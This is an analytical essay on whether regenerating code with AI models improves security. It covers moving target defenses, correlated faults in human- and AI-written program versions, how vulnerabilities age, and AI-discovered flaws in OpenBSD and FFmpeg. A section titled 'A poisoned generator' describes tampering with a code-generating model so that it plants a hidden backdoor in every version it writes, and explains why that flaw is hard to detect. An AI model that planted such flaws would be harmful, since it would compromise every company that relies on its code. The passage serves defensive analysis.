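A defense that keeps changing can also make a system easier to attack. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, studied this at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center. In their model, a server rotates among *n* configurations, such as different operating systems, and an attacker wants to keep access to it for a time *T*. The attacker has an exploit for any given configuration with probability *e*. The server switches configuration after every interval *h*, which removes the attacker's software, and the defender detects each new break-in with probability *p*. The attacker's chance of success is

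[1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ] × (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *k* = (*T*/*h*) × (*n*/2).

As the defender adds configurations, the first part, the chance that the attacker has an exploit for at least one of them, rises, while the second part, the chance that the attacker escapes detection through all *k* break-ins, falls.

In one example, an attacker wants to stay for 24 hours on a server that switches configurations every hour. The attacker has a 10% chance of having an exploit for each configuration and a 1% chance of being detected at each break-in. With only one configuration, which is equivalent to having no defense, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time. With six, the attacker succeeds 23% of the time, so the defense makes the server more vulnerable. It starts to help only at about 19 configurations, and with 50 the attacker almost never succeeds.

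This model covers attackers who need continued access. For an attacker who needs only one break-in to steal a file, each new configuration is another opportunity, and so is each regenerated version of the code. If each version independently has a 10% chance of containing a vulnerability that an attacker can use, the chance that at least one of twelve monthly versions has one is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, compared with 10% for a single version kept all year. In practice the gap is smaller, because attackers have a whole year to study the single version and are more likely to find a vulnerability in it.

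*Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, another Sandia paper, notes that more than ten years of research on these defenses had produced only a few widely used ones, most notably ASLR. The paper attributes this to many of the others breaking things that users and administrators depend on, so that the inconvenience outweighs the security. ASLR is an exception because, by the paper's estimate, it adds less than 1% to the burden on users while increasing the effort an attack takes by about a quarter. Combined with a protection that stops programs from running data as code, it increases that effort by more than 160%. These percentages are rough because they come from the researchers' ratings of how hard each step of an attack is.

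Regeneration is more disruptive than ASLR because it can change how the code behaves, and people and other programs rely on that behavior, including behavior that nobody promised. ASLR changes only memory addresses, which matter to hardly anyone except attackers.

### How to measure the benefit

No published experiment has measured whether regenerating source code stops attackers. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed protections against AI-assisted attacks and found no test of any of them against an AI attacker.

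A useful experiment could start with 50 components that read files or messages from strangers, including an image reader. The researchers would divide the servers running each component into four groups:

1. The first group keeps its code and receives ordinary patches.
2. The second also receives ordinary patches, but reinstalls its current code every week.
3. The third installs a newly generated version every week, the same one on every server.
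4. The fourth also installs new versions weekly, but every server gets a different one.

The second group must reinstall the same code for the comparison to be fair. Any replacement removes an intruder's software and gives the program a new memory layout, so without this group the researchers might credit the new code with the effects of a clean restart. All four groups should use ASLR and pass the same tests.

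The attackers would be AI agents with equal budgets. Half would keep their notes and exploits from week to week, and half would start each week with nothing. If the agents with notes broke into regenerated servers much sooner than the others, some of their earlier work would have stayed useful after the code changed, whereas if they broke in no sooner, the change would have made that work worthless. The researchers should record which exploits kept working and whether each one depended on memory, on a mistake in the program's logic or on a gap in the specification.

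They should also measure how long each server was open to attack, what each break-in cost and what the defender spent on generating and testing code. Repeating the experiment with versions that lasted an hour, a day and a month would show how often the code has to change before attackers can't keep up. If the third and fourth groups did no better than the second, a company could get the same protection by reinstalling the code it already has.

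## Do regenerated versions share the same faults?

An exploit can survive regeneration if the new version fails on the same input as the old one. Engineers have studied shared failures since the late 1970s, when some hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which *N* teams each write a program from the same specification. All the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The Airbus A310 airliner used a simpler form in the 1980s, with two separately developed programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings. The system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much.

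Supporters of the method assumed that the programs would fail independently, so a failure in one would not make a failure in another more likely. If two programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, both will fail on only one input in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests on all 27 and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

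Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. The specification required programs to compare angles using a supplied function of limited precision. Four students compared the cosines of the angles instead, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes gives a different answer after rounding. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which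 an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

The result applies to one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. In 2005 Cai, Lyu and Vouk reported far fewer joint failures in an experiment with better-trained programmers and a more stable specification. How often versions fail together therefore depends on how people develop them.

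### Why separate work doesn't make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why we should expect different versions to share faults. They treated each version as a random draw from all the programs that a population of programmers might write. The same reasoning applies to a generator, since each run produces one of the many programs it might have written.

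Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly drawn program fails on input *x*. If someone draws two programs separately, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². To find how often they fail together in use, take the average of θ² over all inputs, counting each input as often as users supply it. This average is written E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much θ differs between inputs, is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

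P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be (E[θ])². The variance term adds to this probability and is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. So when some inputs are harder than others, two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers never communicate.

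Suppose an image reader receives each of 100 pictures equally often. Every possible version reads 99 of them correctly, but half fail on the last one, so θ is 0 for 99 pictures and 0.5 for one. The average failure rate is 0.5/100 = 0.005. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.5²/100 = 0.0025, which is 100 times higher.

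For regeneration, the more useful number is the chance that the new version fails on an input that defeated the old one. This is E[θ²]/E[θ], or 0.0025/0.005 = 50%. An attacker who kept a picture that defeated one version could expect it to defeat six of the next twelve monthly versions. If versions failed independently, the picture would have a 0.5% chance of defeating each one, or about one monthly version every 17 years.

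Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, such as in different languages. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the failure chances under the two methods, then

P(both fail) = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Suppose a second generator always handles the bad picture correctly but fails half the time on one of the other 99. A version from the first generator and a version from the second would then never fail on the same picture, whereas versions that failed independently sometimes would.

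A team could alternate between two generators each month. An attacker's knowledge of the first generator's version would be useless against the second's, but could become useful again the following month, when the team switched back.

### AI programs compared with human ones

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues applied these models to AI-written code in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, published in July 2026. They had 14 AI models write programs for three programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Pascal, and collected thousands of programs that people had submitted years earlier for the same problems. They discarded programs that failed every test.

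They then looked at pairs of programs, counting a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same test. The improvement is the average failure rate of single programs divided by that of pairs. To see what happens with more reliable software, they repeatedly removed the worst programs and recalculated the improvement. If failures are independent and each program fails once in 10,000 tests, a pair fails once in 100 million, a 10,000-fold improvement.

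In the 3n+1 problem, a program starts with a whole number and halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. It repeats this until it reaches 1 and counts the steps. In the Factovisors problem, a program decides whether one number divides the factorial of another.

| Pair | Improvement on 3n+1, with single programs failing once in 10,000 tests | Improvement on Factovisors, with single programs failing once in 100,000 tests |
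|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One human and one AI program | 6,342 | 407 |
| Any pair, if failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

On 3n+1, the AI programs' failures overlapped much less than the human programs' failures did. On Factovisors they overlapped more, and failures were far from independent for every type of pair. When one AI program failed a Factovisors test, the chance that another failed the same test was about 1 in 119, compared with 1 in 100,000 if their failures had been independent.

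For both problems, pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program had the least in common. If this holds for larger software, and the generator doesn't copy the old code's mistakes, the first regeneration of handwritten code will change its faults more than later regenerations will.

The third problem is to find the prime factors of a factorial. The commercial AI models produced 4,244 usable programs, but only 523 passed every test. On most of the tests that people usually passed, more than a fifth of the AI programs failed. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models could not meet requirements such as the exact layout of the output. Rewriting a program with the same models would not help much with such mistakes.

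Using different languages did help: when AI programs for 3n+1 failed once in 20,000 tests on average, pairing one in C++ with one in Java improved reliability by a factor of 44,378, more than twice what would be expected if their failures were independent. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, also made the programs' failures more varied on two of the three problems. But it produced more broken programs too. The number of Factovisors programs that passed at least one test fell from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest.

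Almeida and colleagues warn that contest problems do not represent industrial software and that the ones they used may have been in the models' training data. They also advise caution about the largest improvements, because one remaining type of fault can dominate a group of very reliable programs. One mixed group improved by a factor of more than 2.9 million, but almost all the reliability came from the human-written programs.

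The AI results also combine programs from 14 models, but a team that regenerates a component every month will probably use the same model for long periods.

### Asking the same model again

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares programs from the same model with programs from different models. Twelve models wrote five programs for each combination of problem, language and prompt style, across 224 contest problems and five languages. In about two thirds of pairs, the programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent.

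Taking a majority vote among three programs should remove many failures if the programs fail independently. Voting achieved 44% of that expected gain when the programs came from different models, but only 27% when all three came from the same model. Rewording the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made little difference, so a team can't expect much new variety from telling its usual model to try something different.

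Programs can also share a fault even when they fail in different ways. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 faulty programs for one problem about regions on a grid. The programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, rather than on where the values were.

The study did not include the most capable models available, and programs written by better models will fail less often. But the stronger models in the study still tended to repeat the mistakes they did make, although they shared fewer mistakes with other models.

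*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the initial 200 tests. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

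Most of the faulty programs got the same two requirements wrong, both of which involve checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, thin triangle, a much smaller circle can cover them. Changing the programming language often didn't remove the mistake. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

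Some programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also repeated a type of mistake that the students made with cosines in 1986. The programs measured an angle in a way that was equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the supplied comparison function.

However, none of the programs accepted from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed, so changing the generator can remove a fault that others share. Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, so their results show how faults overlap between generators, but not how often one generator repeats its own mistakes.

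### Repeated security mistakes

*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies security faults more directly than contest tests do. The researchers asked six models to write web applications such as online shops and blogs, and used two automatic scanners to look for vulnerabilities. For many of the tasks, they gave each model five differently worded requests for the same application.

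A fault counted as repeated if the same problem appeared in the same feature, such as the login page, in more than one of the five programs. On average, 12% of the faults from xAI's Grok were repeated, 21% of those from Claude 4.5 Opus, 23% of those from GPT-5.2 and 36% of those from Composer, a model from the company that makes the programming tool Cursor. Most faults appeared in only one of the five programs, which is encouraging for supporters of regeneration.

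However, five attempts are too few to show that a fault will not return. Suppose every fault has a one in ten chance of appearing in each new program. Of the faults that appear in any of five programs, only about 20% will appear in more than one. That is close to the figures for Claude and GPT-5.2, yet a team that regenerated its code monthly would reintroduce each of these faults about once a year. In practice, some faults probably appear almost every time and others very rarely.

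Kordonsky and colleagues also found that between 42% and 59% of the faults in one kind of application reappeared when the same model wrote other kinds. For every model, this was higher than the share of faults repeated within one kind. They take this as evidence that models have general coding habits. The comparison is not quite fair, because the four other kinds of application included many more programs in which a fault could reappear.

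Better evidence that a model repeats its faults comes from a test in which researchers predicted the faults in a new program from those in the same model's earlier programs. For 69% of programs, their predictions included at least one fault that one of the scanners reported, compared with 10% for random lists of the same length. In a manual check, about a fifth to a quarter of the scanners' findings were not genuine problems.

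Different models also share some weaknesses. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) tested 20 models and found that nearly all had the same three most common types of vulnerability. These were letting a user's text run as a command on the computer, accepting dangerous uploaded files, and integer overflow, in which a calculation exceeds the largest number the program can store. The regenerated image reader that miscalculated the memory for a huge picture had an integer overflow. Two programs with the same type of vulnerability won't necessarily fail on the same input, but an attacker can use the common types to decide where to look.

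### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Most of these measurements are averages over random or typical inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, an input that users almost never supply hardly affects the result, but an attacker can look for the input with the highest θ, however rare it is. Suppose nine out of ten generated versions mishandle pictures of more than a billion pixels, which ordinary users never open. Tests with ordinary pictures would miss the fault, but an attacker could make nine out of ten versions fail with the same file.

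The tests for 3n+1 show how this can happen. Almeida and colleagues used starting numbers no higher than 100, for which the calculation never goes above 9,232. Starting from 113,383, it reaches 2,482,111,348, which is too large for the signed 32-bit format programmers often use for whole numbers. Two programs could agree on all 5,000 tests and both fail when started from 113,383.

Nogueira and colleagues separately tested inputs at the limits of what each problem allowed, such as the largest permitted values. The share of pairs with significant overlap rose from 66% to 72%, and the difference between same-model and different-model pairs roughly doubled. Attackers often try extreme values, so the overlap that matters for security is probably greater than the averages.

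An exploit for one version may not work on another, even when both fail on the same input. Two versions of an image reader may overflow on the same picture, but the extra bytes can overwrite harmless data in one and let the attacker control the program in the other. The attacker may have to rebuild the exploit, but doesn't have to find the shared fault again.

If the team adds each discovered attack to its tests, users are safe from that exact input even if the generator keeps making the same mistake. To stop an attacker who changes the input slightly, the team also has to test for the underlying mistake.

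### A poisoned generator

The shared faults described so far were all accidental. Someone could also create one deliberately by tampering with a generator's training data, instructions or tools so that it puts a hidden flaw into every version of a certain kind of component. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ would be 1 for the attacker's chosen input and unchanged for all others. Eckhardt and Lee note that in the extreme case, where all versions share every fault, running several is no more reliable than running one.

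Regenerating code more often doesn't protect against a flaw that the generator repeats, because the attacker knows about the flaw before the new version exists. Giving every customer a different version doesn't help either if the same generator writes them all. The flaw could also reach companies that share no code but use the same generator.

Compilers present a similar danger. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the program that checks users' passwords. It also builds this behavior into any new copy of the compiler, so the source code of neither program shows the tampering. Researchers later showed how to detect this by building the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler and checking that the final results are identical. That check doesn't work for AI generators, because two untampered generators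 will write different code from the same specification.

A team can compare how the two programs behave, but it will notice the flaw only if it happens to try the attacker's input. A second generator is also less useful if both models were trained on the same tampered public material.

A proof checker would catch only flaws that violate the policy it checks, so someone has to search the code for other flaws. An auditor who finds a flaw in one version can search for it in the rest, and provenance records would identify every version the generator wrote. The team could then use another generator to replace them all quickly, which would be much harder without practice in regenerating its software.

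### Measuring how often faults return

None of these studies had one generator rewrite a realistic component many times and then tested whether attacks on one version also worked on the others. Researchers could do this without running a live service. They might choose 50 components of the kind proposed for the experiment on attackers, each with a public history of vulnerabilities. One generator would write each component 300 times from a fixed specification, without seeing the old code.

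The researchers would run all 300 versions on the inputs that triggered past vulnerabilities. AI agents would also look for new vulnerabilities in some of the versions, and the researchers would try each successful attack on the other 299. The fraction of versions that fail on an input is an estimate of θ for that input. If none fails, the researchers can be 95% confident that θ is below 1%.

Generating the code might not cost much. Kordonsky and colleagues spent $419 on 900 web applications, or about 47 cents each. At that price, 15,000 programs would cost about $7,000. Larger components would cost more, and searching for vulnerabilities would add to the total.

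Researchers should report the full range of θ, because an average could hide a fault that appears in every version. Attackers would gain little by keeping attacks that typically worked on one in 1,000 other versions, but if attacks typically worked on half, the same attack would be usable for about six months a year under monthly regeneration. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with a rival company's model and with the next model from the same company, since teams will usually switch when a better one comes out. Giving the generator a list of earlier faults would show whether the list helps it avoid them.

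Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can show that versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. Even showing with 95% confidence that two versions fail together on fewer than one input in a billion would take about three billion tests without a joint failure.

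## Does code become safer with age?

Newly generated code may repeat some of the old code's faults and will probably add a few new ones. Whether a team benefits from replacing its code depends on how many faults the old code still had. People who prefer to keep their code expect that number to have fallen over the years as users, auditors and attackers found faults and programmers fixed them.

### OpenBSD over 22 years

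OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) traced 140 vulnerabilities reported in it between 1998 and 2005 to the versions that introduced them. At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since the first, so the researchers could study the same code as it aged. People reported 58 of the vulnerabilities in this original code during the first half of the period and 28 during the second.

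A statistical model fitted to the dates suggests that these reports slowed from one every 20 days to one every 42, and that about a third of the original vulnerabilities remained at the end. Half of the vulnerabilities that people found had gone undetected for at least 2.6 years.

Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking, and nobody recorded how many were. Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, examined four operating systems. For three of them, the data could not rule out that people were finding vulnerabilities at a constant rate. Ozment and Schechter point out that the database Rescorla used did not reliably record when each vulnerability arose.

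Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. In both programs, the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines generally fell over time. Part of that fall is an illusion, since people have had less time to find faults in the latest releases. Newly added code showed no clear trend, with some releases introducing many vulnerabilities and others few. The software seems to have become safer because people repaired existing code, not because programmers had learned to write safer code.

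### How fast vulnerabilities disappear

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and PHP. The researchers used the dates on which programmers had last changed the affected lines to estimate when each vulnerability arose. The estimate for a single vulnerability can be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancel out in an average. They checked this on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced.

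On average, a vulnerability lasted 1,501 days, or 4.1 years. Project averages ranged from 758 days for Chromium to 3,169 for tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which is what would result if people were equally likely to find a vulnerability on any day, however long it had been there.

Let *d*₀ be the number of vulnerabilities per million lines of new code, and λ their average lifetime in years. The number left after *t* years is then

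*d*(*t*) = *d*₀e^(−*t*/λ).

Google applied this reasoning to its own software in 2024. With λ = 2.5 years, based on experience with Android and Chromium, five-year-old code has e² ≈ 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. With the λ of 4.1 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, it has 3.4 times fewer.

From about 2019, Android's programmers wrote more and more of their new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, but they left most of the old C and C++ code in place and only fixed its faults. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most of the code was still in the unsafe languages. If the old code had not become safer, it alone would have kept the number of memory errors high. Google was also strengthening the old code in other ways, so age may explain only part of the fall.

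### What replacement does to the average

Suppose a team replaces its code every *T* years and each new version starts again at *d*₀. The average number of vulnerabilities per million lines is the area under one stretch of the curve, divided by its length:

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *d*₀e^(−*t*/λ) d*t* = *d*₀(λ/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/λ)).

| Time between replacements | Average if λ = 2.5 years | Average if λ = 4.1 years |
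|---|---|---|
| One month | 98% of *d*₀ | 99% of *d*₀ |
| Three months | 95% | 97% |
| One year | 82% | 89% |
| Five years | 43% | 58% |
| Ten years | 25% | 37% |

With λ = 2.5 years, a team that replaces its code every quarter has almost four times as many vulnerabilities, on average, as one that replaces it every ten years. The difference is much larger for a team that already has old code. After ten years, only 1.8% of the original vulnerabilities remain, so switching to quarterly replacement would leave the team with about 52 times as many, on average.

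The formula depends above all on somebody finding and fixing the faults, because code doesn't improve just by getting older. If hardly anyone examines a component and λ is 25 years, keeping it for ten years reduces the average only to 82% of *d*₀. The formula also treats all vulnerabilities as equally easy to find and leaves out any that programmers add while maintaining the code. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that, on average, at least four separate edits, often made during maintenance, contribute to a vulnerability.

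Another assumption is that each new version starts with as many vulnerabilities per line as the old one did. This may be too pessimistic, because a team can give the generator a list of past faults and test every version for them. But a rewritten program may be longer. One AI rewrite of curl had nearly twice as many lines as the original, so with the same number of vulnerabilities per line it would have had nearly twice as many vulnerabilities in total.

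### Starting with fewer faults

Changing the language can lower *d*₀ considerably. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the historical rate for Android's C and C++ code at about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In about five million lines of Rust, the Android team had found one, a buffer overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF, fixed before release. That is about 0.2 per million lines, a rate 5,000 times lower.

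One fault is a weak basis for a rate, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. One observed fault is statistically compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6, still only 1.1 per million lines. People have also had less time to find faults in the newer Rust code, but with λ = 2.5 years, they would already have found a third of the faults in year-old code. For memory errors alone, C code would need about 21 years of repairs to match new Rust code.

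The overall benefit is much smaller, because Rust does little about other kinds of vulnerability. Suppose 76% of a program's vulnerabilities are memory errors, as in Android in 2019, and Rust prevents all of these but none of the others. New Rust code then starts at 24% of *d*₀. If a team replaces it every quarter, it averages 23%, about the same as C code kept for ten years. For curl, where Stenberg's count suggests Rust would have prevented only 17% of recent vulnerabilities, quarterly Rust versions would average 79%, more than three times the ten-year figure for C.

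A team starting a new program would do best to write it in Rust and then keep it. Over ten years, the program would have on average 6% as many vulnerabilities as new C code. The case for rewriting old code is weaker, because after five years of repairs, C code has lost 86% of its vulnerabilities, more than the 76% that Rust would have prevented. On these assumptions, rewriting C code in Rust immediately reduces the number of vulnerabilities only if the C code is less than about three and a half years old.

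This calculation somewhat understates the case for rewrites. Memory errors tend to be more severe than other faults, and a translation that starts from repaired code, as Google's translation of giflib did, can keep many of the repairs. Even so, Google concluded in 2024 that it did not need to rewrite all its old C and C++ code.

### The honeymoon effect

Extra faults do little harm if the code is replaced before anyone finds them. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) argued that attackers need time to learn a new release, so its users have a quiet period at first, which the paper called the honeymoon effect.

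"Familiarity Breeds Contempt" examined 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server, and recorded when exploitable vulnerabilities became public. If people found vulnerabilities at a steady rate, the first would take longer to appear after release than the second took to follow it in about half of the releases. The first took longer in 62% of them. The median wait for the first vulnerability was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

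In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability to become public also affected earlier versions. Clark and colleagues therefore warned that reusing code can help attackers, who already know it. However, about a fifth of new releases contained a vulnerability that was already public when they came out. Including these cases lowered the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, which is what a steady rate would produce.

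In *Moving Targets* (2014), Clark, Collis and colleagues looked for the effect in Firefox. In 2011, Mozilla had started releasing a new version of the browser every six weeks, each adding an average of 290,000 lines of code and removing 160,000. Mozilla also offered organizations an extended-support edition, which received little except security fixes for about a year. Both editions came from the same code, so comparing them shows roughly how the additional changes affected security.

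While Mozilla supported both editions of its browser, people disclosed 465 vulnerabilities in the fast-changing edition and 420 in the other. All 420 affected both editions. Of the remaining 45, only five originated in the version that was current when people disclosed them. The new code had not made the browser noticeably more vulnerable in the short term, which the researchers attributed to attackers not having had time to learn it.

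Slow discovery could produce a similar result without any learning. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerabilities in Firefox had an average lifetime of 1,339 days. At that rate, people would find only 3% of a version's new vulnerabilities in its first six weeks. In the Firefox study, about 16% of the 617 vulnerabilities disclosed after the change originated in the fast releases, and people disclosed 41.5% of those while the release was still current. Neither explanation fits that share well. Disclosures also rose from an average of 22 every six weeks before the change to 30 afterwards, although the numbers varied widely and most of the vulnerabilities were in older code.

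Firefox carried most of its new code, with any faults, into the next version. Regeneration would discard a version completely, including faults that nobody had found. If attackers need μ years on average to find each fault, the average share of a version's faults that they know about is

1 − (μ/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/μ)).

If code is replaced every quarter and attackers need an average of 2.5 years to find each fault (μ = 2.5 years), they know only about 5% of the faults at any time. This is the best argument for accepting code that has more faults. But it holds only if each version has different faults and attackers are slow. If attackers need an average of one month per fault, they know about 68%.

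### What AI found in old code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old vulnerability that the model found in OpenBSD, so the flaw had gone unnoticed throughout the period that Shi and colleagues studied.

The fault was in how OpenBSD handled confirmations that data had arrived. The sender numbers the bytes, the receiver reports which ranges it has, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked the end of each reported range but not the start. If an attacker sent a start about two billion away from the real byte numbers, a subtraction overflowed, and OpenBSD treated the start as both below a gap and above everything received so far. It then deleted the only gap on its list and tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, which crashed the whole machine.

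The researchers had run the model a thousand times to look for vulnerabilities. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this fault cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

With λ = 4.1 years, about one vulnerability in 700 should last 27 years, so a single very old fault is not very surprising. But Carlini and colleagues report thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and say that many of those the model finds are ten or twenty years old. This points to a weakness in the decay formula, because λ is an average over the vulnerabilities that people found and leaves out any they could not find.

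Suppose new code has 100 vulnerabilities, and people can find only 80 of them with the methods of the time. With λ = 2.5 years, one or two of the 80 remain after ten years, along with the other 20. The old code then has about a fifth as many vulnerabilities as new code, whereas the formula predicts about 1/55 as many. When a better method appears, the first people to use it, whether defenders or attackers, can find the other 20.

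The age of a line can also be misleading. Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used library for reading video. FFmpeg divides each picture into numbered parts and uses the number 65,535 to mark places that belong to no part. If a picture has 65,536 parts, one of them has that number, so FFmpeg treats a place outside the picture as part of it. Programmers introduced this bug in 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganized the code. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed it for the next 16 years.

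### Finding faster than fixing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to the model so they could search important software for vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity in about a month. Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery* gives a separate count of 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, 6,202 of them rated high or critical.

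Fixes came much more slowly than reports. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97, or 6%, according to its count on Openwall. Maintainers had fixed and published 75 of the 530 reported vulnerabilities that were high or critical severity. A fix took about two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

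These discoveries weaken age as evidence of safety. Before 2026, a company could reasonably be reassured that skilled people had examined its image reader for ten years and found few flaws recently. Now it has to ask whether anyone has searched the code with a current model, because if nobody has, an attacker may be the first to do so.

The same models can also make old code safer much faster, if people keep up with the repairs. If AI shortened the average lifetime of a vulnerability from 2.5 years to three months, code that a team kept for ten years would average 2.5% of *d*₀ instead of 25%. Code that the team replaced every quarter would still average 63%. Faster repair would therefore increase the advantage of keeping code, if the search for vulnerabilities started only after release.

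A team that regenerates its code could run the search before release instead. A model that can find faults people missed for decades should also find many of the simpler ones that people used to discover over the years, so new code might start out nearly as clean as old code. But the team would pay for the search every time it regenerated the code. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000, so searching a new version of a similar library every month would cost about $120,000 a year. A team that kept its code would pay for one full search, then mostly for checking its edits, and for another search when a better model came out.

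### Are vulnerabilities sparse or plentiful?

All of this assumes that finding and fixing faults noticeably reduces the number left. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) traces a long dispute about this. The security expert Dan Geer argued that if vulnerabilities are sparse, every repair makes software safer, but that if they are dense, one more repair is "essentially irrelevant to security". Ozment and Schechter's results support the view that vulnerabilities are sparse, while Rescorla's are compatible with the view that they are dense.

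Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos try to settle the dispute with a proof. They wrote a 622-line C program that contains 11 vulnerabilities and writes a new module with five more each time it runs. After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* vulnerabilities, so the number has no upper limit.

The proof is valid but has little relevance to ordinary software. An image reader doesn't write new modules for itself, and any one version of it has a limited number of places where an attacker could do harm. The example is a better model of regeneration, because a generator that keeps writing new versions can keep producing new vulnerabilities, even though each version has a limited number of them.

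In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (July 2026), Josh Aas also starts from a limited number of vulnerabilities. ISRG is the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, which provides free security certificates for websites. Aas reasoned that fixing one vulnerability leaves one fewer, although any change, even a repair, might add another. He guessed that projects with enough money and motivation could remove most of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, perhaps "as much as 95%". With λ = 2.5 years, ordinary discovery and repair would take seven and a half years to remove 95%.

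Aas expects most other projects to become extremely vulnerable. Some can't afford the searches or don't have enough programmers to make repairs, and others can't deliver updates to their users quickly. His 95% figure is a guess, but the division he describes is plausible because attackers can search neglected code with similar models. Two programs of the same age could then differ enormously in safety. Aas advises projects to have AI models audit all their existing code and then review every addition. He also expects the move to languages like Rust to continue, partly because some projects will receive more reports than they can fix one at a time.

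### Comparing old code with new

None of these studies compared mature code with AI-written replacements for it. Researchers could do so with the 50 components proposed for the earlier experiments, if they chose ones at least ten years old. For each component, they would prepare four programs:

- the old code as it is
- the old code after an AI audit and repairs
- a new version as the generator wrote it
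- a new version after an equally expensive audit and repairs

Researchers comparing old code with new versions should generate the new versions in both the original language and Rust. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the code's age or its language.

A different company's model and a team of human experts would then search all the programs, with the same budget for each. The researchers should count exploitable vulnerabilities per component, since a count per line would favor needlessly long programs. They should also check whether the model does better on the old code because it saw that code, or published reports of its faults, during training.

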